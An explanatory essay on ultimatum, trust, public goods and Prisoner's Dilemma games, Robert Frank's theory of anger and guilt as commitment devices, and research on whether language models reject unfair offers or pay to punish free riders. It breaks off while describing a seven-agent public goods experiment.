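# Do language models punish unfairness and keep promises in economic games?

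## What do these games measure, and where do anger and guilt come in?

Economic games are short exchanges, usually for real money, in which each player's earnings depend on what the other players choose. Behavioural economists use them to test whether people will give up money to reject an unfair deal, punish someone who benefits from a group's effort without contributing, or repay trust. Since 2022, researchers have run the same games with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

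A person who turns down money in one of these games may well be angry, but a language model could have made the same choice for different reasons. Telling these reasons apart requires some knowledge of the games, how people play them, and the economist Robert Frank's theory of what anger and guilt are good for. It also requires distinguishing one-shot games from repeated ones. In a one-shot game, two players meet only once, so retaliation and reputation cannot matter. In a repeated game, they meet over several rounds, so even a selfish player may have reason to behave well.

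### The ultimatum game

Two players have $10 to divide. The proposer offers a split, say $8 for himself and $2 for the responder, who accepts or rejects it. They get those amounts if she accepts and nothing if she rejects. A responder who cares only about her own money accepts any positive sum, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest sum the rules allow.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum game experiment with a grant of 1,000 German marks that Güth received at a workshop in 1977 (Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*). They published the results in 1982, and Falk summarizes them in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The 21 proposers offered 37% of the money on average, and seven of them offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to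 32%, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

Those are small numbers, but the pattern has held up. Proposers in the standard game offer 40 to 50% on average, and responders almost always accept offers of that size. Researchers disagree on how steeply acceptance falls for lower offers. Güth and Kocher write that it drops quickly towards zero for offers under 20%, while Sanfey and colleagues (2003) write in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* that responders refuse about half of offers of around 20%.

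The responder's choice is more informative than the proposer's. A proposer who offers $5 may be fair-minded or may fear a refusal, and *Neural correlates of economic game playing* attributes the even splits largely to the responder's power to say no. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 in a one-shot game has no such financial motive, because rejection leaves both players with nothing.

Context affects offers a good deal. In one experiment described in the same review, proposers offered $4.37 on average when they had drawn the role at random, but $3.08 when they had earned it in a contest and the instructions referred to sellers and buyers. Responders rejected about a tenth of the offers in both versions, which suggests that they accepted the proposer's claim to more. People in this game, then, punish splits they regard as undeserved, and a few words in the instructions can change which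 splits those are.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, gave two anonymous players $10 each. The trustor can send any part of the $10 to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much to return. If the trustor sends everything, the trustee has $40 and can make both players better off by returning $15, which leaves the trustor with $15 and the trustee with $25. But the trustee doesn't have to return anything. A self-interested trustee keeps it all, and a trustor who expects this sends nothing.

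According to EconPort's summary of the experiment, also titled *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money. They sent $5.16 on average, and five sent the full $10. The average trustor got back about 50 cents less than he had sent. Of the 28 trustees whose trustors had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing. EconPort counts another twelve who returned more than the trustor had sent, while *Reciprocal Motives* counts eleven.

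The experimenters then ran the game with new players who first read a summary of what the earlier group had done. Trustors sent about the same amount as before ($5.36), but now came out $1.10 ahead on average. The evidence that trustees behaved differently is fairly weak, significant only at the 10% level, but the change fits the idea that people judge what they owe by what others have done.

As in the ultimatum game, the second mover's choice is easier to interpret. *Reciprocal Motives* points out that a trustor may send money out of generosity, without expecting any back. The trustee's repayment comes from either kindness or a sense of obligation, since the rules leave no other reason to repay.

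### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whether the other player cooperates ($5 against $3) or defects ($1 against $0), so two self-interested players both defect and get $1 each. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, write the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection and S the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone.

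Many people cooperate anyway, and what they have learned about the game seems to matter. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, asked whether exposure to the self-interest model changes how people behave. Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, reports that Frank and others found students of neoclassical economics much more likely to play selfishly than, for instance, students of astronomy.

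Experimenters often let the players talk before they choose. A statement such as "I will cooperate" does not itself change the payoffs or bind anyone, so a self-interested listener should ignore it. All the promises discussed in later sections are of this kind.

The public goods game spreads the same dilemma over a group. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Every token that a player put into the common pool paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A player who contributed *g* therefore earned

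20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of the group).

Each token a player contributes brings the group 1.6 tokens but leaves that player 0.6 tokens worse off. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. Self-interested players contribute nothing in every round.

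People start by contributing about half and drift towards the predicted contribution of nothing. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions started at 40 to 60% of the endowment, but in the final round 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

Their own experiment added a second stage to each round, in which every player saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher one token, two cost two, three cost four, and ten cost 30. If each of the three contributors assigns two points to the free rider with 44 tokens, he loses 60% and is left with 17.6, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. The threat of this would deter him if he believed it, but punishing costs each contributor two tokens and earns her none, so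 a self-interested player would not do it. Economists call paying to punish someone costly punishment, or third-party punishment when the punisher is an onlooker whom the free riding did not harm.

The students punished each other, and the further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points he received. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, contributions averaged 3.7 tokens when punishment was not allowed and 11.5 when it was. In groups that stayed together, they averaged 7.5 and 17.0, and in the last round with punishment, 82.5% of these players contributed all 20 tokens.

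Fehr and Gächter tested whether people punished to get better behaviour from players they expected to meet again. They ran two further sessions in which no two players met more than once, and told the players so. Contributions were statistically indistinguishable from those in the reshuffled groups, and people still punished in the final round. Punishment cut total earnings by about 40% in the first round, and in the reshuffled groups it took nine rounds to produce a net gain.

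### Frank's argument: why it can pay to have a temper

These results raise the question of why anyone would be disposed to throw money away. Frank's answer, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), starts from what he calls the commitment problem, and Ridley retells two of his examples. In the first, a farmer wants to stop a neighbour's cattle from straying into his wheat, but a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. If both men are purely rational, the neighbour knows that the farmer will never sue, so the cattle stray. In the second, two friends think of opening a restaurant, but the cook could pad the food bills and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts. Each foresees that the other will be tempted to cheat, so they never open it.

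The farmer and the friends would all gain by binding themselves in advance, because the farmer needs a credible threat and the friends need credible promises. The economist Thomas Schelling had already analysed the external ways of doing this. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows his army cannot retreat. A commitment device is anything that makes a threat or promise believable by changing what the person making it will do when the time comes.

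Frank argued that a person's emotions can serve as the commitment device. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, anger drives people to punish a cheat even when the punishment costs them more than it gains, and guilt restrains them from cheating even when cheating would be profitable. Both emotions work against self-interest at the moment of choice, but they are useful earlier, when other people are deciding how to treat the person who has them. A responder known to reject anything under $4 will be offered $4, while a calm one will be offered $1. Likewise, a trustor will send $10 to a trustee known to feel strong guilt about cheating, but not to one known to act on calculation alone.

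For this to work, other people have to be able to detect the emotion. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing, which is embarrassing at the time but a great advantage in situations that call for trust, if others know that the person blushes. Reed and DeScioli tested the same idea for anger in an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder, who was actually a trained actress, sent a written demand with a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, which was already credible, her expression made no difference. So the angry face seems to have made a demand more credible when it otherwise lacked credibility, as Frank's theory requires.

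Collins doubts Frank's claim that emotions are hard to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy, and notes that concern for reputation can often have the same effect. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game theory behind Frank's account and ask how much of the account holds without it. For the games, though, only the more modest half of Frank's argument matters, namely that anger and guilt push people to act against their own payoff at the time of choosing.

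### Does anger really cause the rejections?

Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, proposed that a responder sees a small offer as unfair, feels anger, and rejects it out of spite. They report that a large experiment supported this sequence, which most later work has tried to confirm or disprove. However, their responders described their feelings before deciding, and being asked about them may have influenced the decision.

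Sanfey and colleagues looked for evidence of anger without relying on people's reports of how they felt. They scanned the brains of 19 people who played responder over $10, ten times with what they believed were human partners and ten times with a computer. The experimenters fixed the offers in advance and made them identical for both kinds of partner. Participants rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they believed a person had made them, which is strong evidence that something besides the amount matters. Unfair offers also raised activity in the anterior insula, a region that researchers associate with negative feelings, and the rise was larger before a rejection than before an acceptance. The brain activity is weaker evidence of anger, because the same region responds to pain, hunger and disgust.

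For the public goods game, the evidence on anger comes from a questionnaire. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people to imagine that they had contributed 16 francs, two others had given 14 and 18, and a fourth had given 2. Their median anger at the fourth member was 6 on a seven-point scale. It was 4 when the others had contributed only 3 to 7 francs. People who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger from others, with a median of 7. This matters for Frank's argument because a threat deters people only if they expect it.

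Some economists think that anger is not needed to explain why responders reject low offers. Under inequity aversion, a player loses satisfaction when payoffs are unequal. Suppose a responder loses α dollars' worth of satisfaction for every dollar by which the proposer comes out ahead. Accepting *y* dollars out of 10 is then worth *y* − α(10 − 2*y*) to her, and rejecting is worth zero. With α = 0.5, she rejects any offer under $2.50. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, defend an account of this kind. In their account, a dislike of being behind, which they equate with spite, is both necessary and sufficient for rejecting positive offers. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), by contrast, model anger explicitly. In their model, a low offer frustrates the responder's expectations, and the frustration turns into anger that may lead her to reject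 the offer.

The two accounts predict different behavior in the impunity game, a variant in which a responder who rejects an offer loses her share but the proposer keeps his. Turning down $2 out of $10 then widens the gap between them from $6 to $8, so an inequity-averse responder always accepts. Yet *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 30 to 40% of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70% in the standard game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. This looks like anger as Frank describes it, a disposition to reject unfair offers even when doing so can achieve nothing.

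*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* points the other way. The impunity rule reduced rejections to a minimum even though participants reported more anger, and frowning at an offer did not predict rejecting it. This suggests that angry people reject mainly when doing so affects the proposer. I don't think the two papers together settle the question.

 
Anger reliably accompanies unfair offers in people, while its share in causing the refusals is still in dispute.

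There is less evidence for guilt in these games. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which previously uncooperative players cooperated more after experimenters induced guilt. Economists have also formalised the emotion as guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect.

### How a language model plays

An experimenter writes a prompt, the text the model responds to, to explain the rules, give the model a role such as responder, name the sum and the offer, and ask for an answer that a program can read, often a single word or number. Some prompts also describe a mood or include a persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse or a ruthless trader. The other player is usually a fixed script, another copy of the model or a different model.

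Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Experimenters therefore submit it dozens or hundreds of times and report the share of rejections. When 40% of people refuse $2, the rate reflects differences between people, but when a model refuses in 40% of runs, it reflects one system's varying answers to the same prompt. A small change to the wording may change the model's rate considerably.

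Separate runs normally share no memory, so a one-shot game with a model is more strictly one-shot than any Fehr and Gächter could run with students. To run a repeated game, the experimenter adds the record of earlier rounds to the prompt. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, also produce text that researchers can search for mentions of fairness or revenge, though it may not accurately describe what determined the choice.

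The $10 is hypothetical, so the model cannot spend it. Much therefore depends on whether the prompt sets a goal. If the prompt instructs the model to earn as much as possible, rejecting an offer violates that instruction. If the prompt leaves the goal open, the model has to infer what a player in this position would want, and it loses nothing by rejecting the offer.

### Three explanations and four ways to separate them

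The simplest explanation is that the model imitates human text. It produces the choice that such text makes likely in the scene, with no state of its own that responds to the stakes. There is plenty of text to draw on. In 2013 Güth and Kocher found more than 24,000 results for "ultimatum bargaining" on Google Scholar, and novels and online forums describe many people who would rather lose money than let someone cheat them.

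A second possibility is that the model has a functional analogue of an emotion, meaning an internal state that arises in the same situations as the emotion and influences choices in the same way, whether or not the model feels anything. An analogue of anger would increase with the unfairness of an offer, increase further if a person rather than a chance device had made it, and make the model more willing to give up money to hurt the proposer. Such a state could have developed through training on human text, because tracking a character's anger helps predict the character's next words. This leaves open whether the state also governs the model's own choices when it receives the offer.

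The remaining explanations are a trained rule and a payoff calculation. After the initial training on text, developers train models to be helpful, honest and fair, which could teach them rules such as "split evenly" or "keep your word". Or the model may calculate the payoffs and choose the larger one, as a textbook player would. Frank's theory doesn't distinguish a rule from an analogue of an emotion, because a rule fixed in advance by training commits its holder just as firmly as a temper does.

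Four observations help.

The first test is whether a model's choice still follows the situation when the wording changes. An experimenter can turn the ultimatum game into a quarrel over shifts or garden plots and keep the payoffs in proportion. A model that rejects $2 only when the prompt resembles the famous experiment is probably reproducing the literature. The reverse test keeps the wording and changes the situation, for example by letting a computer pick the split, as Sanfey and colleagues did. A model that only calculated payoffs would respond the same way whether a person or a computer picked it. Some sensitivity to wording is normal, however, since human offers changed considerably when the game was described in terms of buyers and sellers. A model that imitates people skilfully could also handle new wording, so passing the first test rules out only memorised answers.

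A more direct test is to alter the supposed state. Telling the model in the prompt that it is furious is a weak way to do this, because any good imitator will then write what a furious person would do. Changing the model's internal activity while it runs, with the prompt left alone, is better. If strengthening the pattern that corresponds to anger makes the model reject more offers, and strengthening unrelated patterns by the same amount does not, the anger pattern is part of the cause.

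The cost of punishing bears most directly on Frank's argument, because he holds that emotions are useful only when they make people act against their material interest. Punishment that persists in a one-shot game, even when it is costly to the punisher, is hard to explain as payoff calculation. But a model following a fixed rule might also punish at any cost, so it matters whether punishment varies with the offence. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished more as the offence grew, and a model with an analogue of anger should do the same. The weakness of this test is that a cost stated in a prompt matters only if the model has some reason to want the points.

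Finally, a state triggered by unfair treatment should carry over between games. It should make the model more likely to reject offers, pay to punish a free rider, and treat a partner who has just defected more harshly. A rule learned for one game should affect only that game. But a broad trained norm of fairness would carry over too, so carry-over is stronger evidence of such a state when altering the state also changes the model's behavior.

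## Do language models reject unfair offers?

Refusing a low offer in a one-shot ultimatum game is the simplest case of costly punishment. Some language models refuse such offers, while others accept almost any offer. The same model may answer differently when the prompt gives it a character to play. To compare models with each other and with people, researchers convert refusals into a single measure of a responder's aversion to getting the smaller share.

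### Putting a number on inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the usual formula in 1999. A player who earns *x* while the other player earns *y* gets satisfaction

*U* = *x* − α(*y* − *x*) when behind, and

*U* = *x* − β(*x* − *y*) when ahead.

Here α measures how much the player minds earning less than the other player, and β measures how much she minds earning more. If both are zero, she cares only about her own money.

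Suppose a proposer offers the responder a share *s* of the total, less than half. Accepting puts her behind by 1 − 2*s*, so it is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to her, while rejecting is worth zero. She therefore rejects any share below

α / (1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25%, which is the $2.50 out of $10 from the earlier example. She rejects $2, which is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to her, and accepts $3, which is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. As α grows, the threshold rises towards one half without reaching it, so nobody who fits the formula refuses an equal split. The formula can also be used to find α from a responder's choices. If the lowest share she accepts is *s*, then α = *s*/(1 − 2*s*).

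*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical α in human experiments and 0.2 to 0.3 as the typical β. Those values of α correspond to rejection thresholds of 27% to 33%. In real groups, rejections rise gradually as offers shrink instead of jumping at one threshold, because some people will accept any offer and others will accept only offers close to half.

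The threshold does not depend on the size of the total, so a responder who refuses 20% of $10 should also refuse 20% of $10,000. The formula also has no term for who made the offer, although Sanfey's participants refused low offers more often when they thought a person had made them. And α measures only how much a responder gives up to avoid being behind, so an angry responder and one following a rule could have the same α.

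### Early tests: models playing other people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, ran one of the first experiments with language models as responders. Their prompt described a scene, such as Mr. Wagner having $10 and offering Ms. Huang $4, and stopped just before her decision. The model had to supply "accept" or "reject" for her, rather than say what it would do itself. They used 10,000 pairs of names, every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, and five early GPT models of increasing size.

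The largest model had the characters accept almost every offer of $5 or more and rarely accept $0 or $1, close to what people do, while the smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate. The largest model's answers also depended on the characters' titles. Women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time, while men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time. Aher and colleagues wrote new materials for the other three experiments in their paper in case the models had memorised the originals, but they used the standard ultimatum game.

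In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), Fulin Guo told the model to be fair or selfish instead of assigning names. Araujo and Uhlig's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026) summarises Guo's result as ChatGPT largely playing the way people do.

When a model refuses $1 on behalf of Ms. Huang, or because the prompt calls it fair-minded, the refusal shows that it can portray someone who refuses. That is useful to researchers who want cheap simulated participants, but it is weak evidence of how the model plays when the prompt doesn't describe anyone.

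### What models do without a persona

Araujo and Uhlig deliberately left out personas. They asked six models to state the lowest share of $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 they would accept and to give a reason. The proposer was either a person or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a human responder. They ran each combination at least 50 times, with a fresh memory each time, and got between 597 and 1,400 usable answers from each model.

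The table shows the averages. The α column applies the formula above to each average, so it is only a rough conversion. The number after most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Responder | Lowest acceptable share | Equivalent α | Share offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.23% | 0.002 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.12 | 44.1% |
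| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.15 | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 16.5% | 0.25 | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 1.3 | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 | 62.3% |
| People | 27–33% | 0.6–1.0 | 40–50% |

GPT-5 mini plays almost as standard game theory predicts. The minimum offer it would accept averaged about two cents out of $10 and did not change with the stakes. Mistral had the highest minimum, roughly an equal split, though its answers varied a lot. Only the two smallest models had minimums above the human range, and the other four would accept offers that many people refuse.

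The averages hide how sharply some models' minimum acceptable offers changed with the pairing of proposer and responder or the amount at stake. Llama 3.2 asked for at least half in three of the four pairings, but accepted nearly anything when it played for itself against another AI. Llama 3.3 did almost the reverse. Araujo and Uhlig's regression puts Llama 3.3's minimum below 8% in every pairing except when it played for itself against another AI, where the minimum rises from about 2% of $10 to about half of $10,000. DeepSeek and Gemma instead accepted smaller percentages as the total grew. A stable dislike of getting less than the other player should not produce these patterns.

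The comparison between human and AI proposers bears more directly on anger. A model with something like anger at unfair treatment might be expected to demand more from a person, who can be blamed, than from a machine. The results had no consistent direction. DeepSeek's threshold was about 6 points higher against a human proposer and Llama 3.2's about 13 points higher, but Gemma's was about 3 points lower and Llama 3.3's about 15 points lower. However, the machine in this experiment was another AI model choosing its own offer, so a model might reasonably blame it too.

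A model's stated minimum is weaker evidence that it rejects unfair offers than an actual refusal is. The model gives its minimum before it receives any offer, and people who say they would never take $2 sometimes take it when it is offered.

Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma 3, respond to actual offers. They used totals from 2 to 10 and whole-number offers, and ran each setting 100 times. For each total, the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time was close to 1, the smallest positive offer possible, and they conclude that the model accepts any positive offer.

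The reported α of about 0.454 is hard to reconcile with the acceptance threshold. A responder with that α rejects anything below 24%, which includes both $1 and $2 out of $10, while accepting $1 out of $10 requires an α of 0.125 or less. The small totals probably explain the mismatch. When the total is 4, the smallest positive offer is already 25%, so a responder who takes it could have any α up to 0.5. An estimate that averages over such cases will overstate the model's aversion to getting less than the proposer, so the acceptance threshold is more trustworthy.

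Their estimate of β, about 0.542, is roughly double the human figure. They call β a guilt parameter, but it measures aversion to being ahead, not to letting down someone's expectations. They inferred it from Gemma's near-equal offers, and a proposer may offer half just to avoid a refusal. The evidence that Gemma is more averse to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern, is therefore weaker than the evidence that it rarely refuses offers.

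### Why would a model accept almost anything?

Payoff calculation is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that write out a chain of thought default to maximising expected gains even when the prompt sets no goal. But models that reason this way don't always maximise gains. The distilled DeepSeek model in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment also writes out its thinking, and it asked for 16.5% on average.

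A model's goal can be unsettled. In one transcript, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, whether it preferred $20 or $30. It wrote that as an AI it had no preferences and could not receive money, went back and forth over whether the question was a test, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered $30. A model in this position is guessing what sort of answer the prompt calls for, and in the ultimatum game either refusing or accepting could be a sensible guess.

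A model that accepts any positive offer could also be imitating the economics textbooks it was trained on, which describe a rational responder as taking whatever is offered. Araujo and Uhlig found that many of the models' stated reasons used game-theory terms, sometimes wrongly, for example by appealing to "tit-for-tat" in a game played once. They think copying answers from the experimental literature played little or no role, but their evidence is these stated reasons, which they warn are an unreliable guide to how a model reached its choice.

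Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generous offers in the last column of the table come from the training developers use to make models helpful and polite. They did not test this by comparing models before and after that training.

A model that accepts every offer may still know how people behave. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested whether models can predict people's choices in a range of games from how those people played other games. When predicting responders' choices, models released in 2026 had average errors between 12.4 points (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 20.0 (Gemini 3.1 Flash), with Claude Opus 5 at 15.6. Qwen3-4B had an error of 29.9. GPT-4.1, from 2025, had an error of 15.4, so the newer models have improved little on this task. These results don't show which offers Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 would accept themselves.

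### Responders with a persona

Language models refuse offers more often when the prompt gives them a character, though the evidence is messy. Even a name and gender may be enough. When Corazzini and colleagues told Gemma-7B that it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, its lowest acceptable offer rose from about 1 to about 1.5, and was almost the same for both names.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, gave proposers and responders one of three "beliefs": greedy, fair or selfless. The models either answered directly, reasoned step by step, or first wrote down their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and want.) Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, each played 450 games to split $10,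 for a total of 2,700 games.

The game in this experiment lasted up to five rounds. After a refusal, the proposer made another offer, and both players got nothing only if the responder refused the fifth. Refusing an early offer therefore risked little and might bring a better one, so even a player who cared only about money had reason to do it. A responder told to be greedy should hold out when four rounds remain, but accept the only offer in a one-shot game.

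Nearly all the games ended in a deal, including every game between two fair players. Greedy proposers reached a deal with selfless responders in 95% of games and with greedy responders in 93.7%. They kept only 60 to 64% of the money on average, which left responders with $3.60 to $4. Most people accept offers of that size, so the high rate of agreement is weak evidence of whether these models would accept $1 or $2.

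Yadav and colleagues conclude that theory-of-mind prompts bring the models closer to human norms. For example, when responders reasoned about both players, the shares they accepted were about 0.25 closer to the expected human share than when they simply thought step by step. But the effects of the reasoning method mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for repeated games under the same conditions, while the effects of the assigned beliefs largely remained. In October 2026 the researchers corrected a separate analysis, which had compared combinations of belief and strategy that never occurred. In the corrected version, models almost always chose strategies that matched their assigned belief.

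Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested the small open model Llama 3.1 8B in the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. The model gave away 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers then took the difference in the model's internal activity between the generous and selfish prompts and added or subtracted it while the model played other games without a persona. This also shifted the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. The internal change caused by the persona word therefore seems to affect refusals as well as giving.

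Guan, He and colleagues (2025) also tested responders with personas in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, part of a project called Light Society. They based the personas on real answers to the World Values Survey, which covers details such as a respondent's country, age, education and social class. In a single round, proposers offered 41 out of 100 on average, and responders refused low offers much more often than high ones, as people do.

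Guan and colleagues then had 300 pairs play ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. The rejection rate rose through the middle rounds to a peak of 19.0% in round 7, then fell to about 2% by the end. Better offers cannot explain that drop, since the final offers were lower than the first.

A plausible explanation is that the responders refused strategically. In a repeated game, a refusal can lead the proposer to offer more later, so it becomes less useful as the end approaches and useless in the last round. Players who refused out of something like anger should still refuse low offers in round 10, just as Fehr and Gächter's students still punished free riders in their final round, but the simulated responders mostly stopped refusing. Alternatively, they may have got used to smaller offers by then, or the responders with the lowest offers may have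 been the ones who minded least. Guan and colleagues regard the whole pattern as human-like and note that repeated experiments with people have produced similar curves.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, write that models reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers, but they name no studies in support. Their claim fits the persona experiments better than it fits GPT-5 mini, which accepted almost any offer without being told to maximise its payoff. More accurately, some models accept low offers by default while others reject them, and a prompt can change either behaviour.

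### Refusing on someone else's behalf

People increasingly let language models negotiate for them, which raises the question of whether they think a model should refuse unfair offers. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, predicted that people would not think so, because people tend to see machines as tools and punishing unfairness seems like something a person should do.

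In October 2025, 1,505 American adults rated how socially appropriate it would be for a responder to refuse each possible offer from 0 to 10 out of a total of 10. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen offer matched the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their private opinion. One group rated refusals by a person, and another rated refusals by a language model acting for a person. The proposer was human in both groups.

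The ratings did not differ significantly (p = .171). Participants rated the model's refusals as slightly less appropriate when the offer was very low, by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven splits. Participants may therefore disapprove slightly, but not as strongly as Niszczota and Antoniou predicted.

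People were less tolerant of models that divide the money. In a separate experiment, 1,153 British adults judged a model acting for someone in the dictator game more harshly than a person who made the same split, in eight of the eleven cases. Together, the two results suggest that people are wary of a model that takes a large share for its user but don't object when it turns down a small one.

The models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment were willing to accept lower offers than this norm allows. With the stakes and the type of proposer held constant, five of the six set a lower minimum when advising a person than when playing for themselves. DeepSeek's minimum was about 11 points lower and Llama 3.3's about 10 points lower, while only Llama 3.2 set a higher minimum when advising. On Frank's account, a responder willing to accept low offers invites them, so a proposer who knows that GPT-5 mini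 is deciding can offer a few cents.

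## Do they pay to punish free riders and defectors?

A responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up her own share. In a public goods game, a player can punish more selectively, by paying a small amount to take a larger amount from one free rider. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the only way to punish a partner who defected is to defect in return. Researchers describe language models as punishing in both the public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But defecting against a defector usually saves the player money, so it is much weaker evidence of anger than paying to fine a free rider.

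### Retaliation and costly punishment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player whose partner defects earns nothing by cooperating and $1 by defecting. If the partner has defected once and will probably do so again, defecting in return protects the player's own payoff, so even a player who didn't mind being cheated would do it.

Retaliation can also serve as a selfish player's threat. Under a strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use strategies of this type to prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation when the game is likely enough to continue. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation pays 2 points each, joint defection 1, and a lone defector gets 3. After every round there is an 80% chance of another. Against a grim-trigger partner,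 a player who always cooperates can expect

2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points,

while a player who defects from the start gets 3 points now and 1 in each later round, or

3 + 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 7 points.

Cooperating is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T, R and P are the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. In this game, that threshold is one half.

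This threat works poorly in larger groups. If three contributors stop contributing because a fourth gives nothing, they hurt each other as well as the free rider. A fine hits only the free rider, but the player who pays for it bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits if the free rider then behaves better. A selfish contributor therefore leaves the fining to others, and game theorists call such a player a second-order free rider. On Frank's account, anger is what makes someone pay anyway. (An observer whom the free riding did not harm has still less to gain, and models in that role tend to punish nearly always or hardly ever, as a later section describes.)

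### Seven agents with the power to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models pay for such fines. It adapted an experiment with people from *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006).

Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose to join either a group whose members could punish and reward each other or a group whose members could not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that group's members. Each agent also had a second 20 tokens. After seeing what everyone had contributed, members of the sanctioning group could use these to punish or reward each other, and they kept any they did not spend. Each token spent on punishment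 took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target one.

If all seven join the same group and contribute everything, each gets 1.6 × 20 = 32 tokens from the pool and keeps the second 20, for a total of 52. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20 + 20 = 40. If six contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool pays each member 1.6 × 120 / 7 = 27.4 tokens, so the free rider ends with 67.4 and the others with 47.4. If each of the six then spends one token on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 49.4, less than the 52 it would have had by contributing. One token from each contributor is therefore enough to make free riding unprofitable, but the punishers don't get those tokens back that round.

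A reward moves one token from one agent to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while a punishment destroys four tokens, the one spent and the three removed.

The prompts set no explicit goal. But they asked for the best strategy, and each agent's record of past rounds included its rank, which may have encouraged it to think about its own score.

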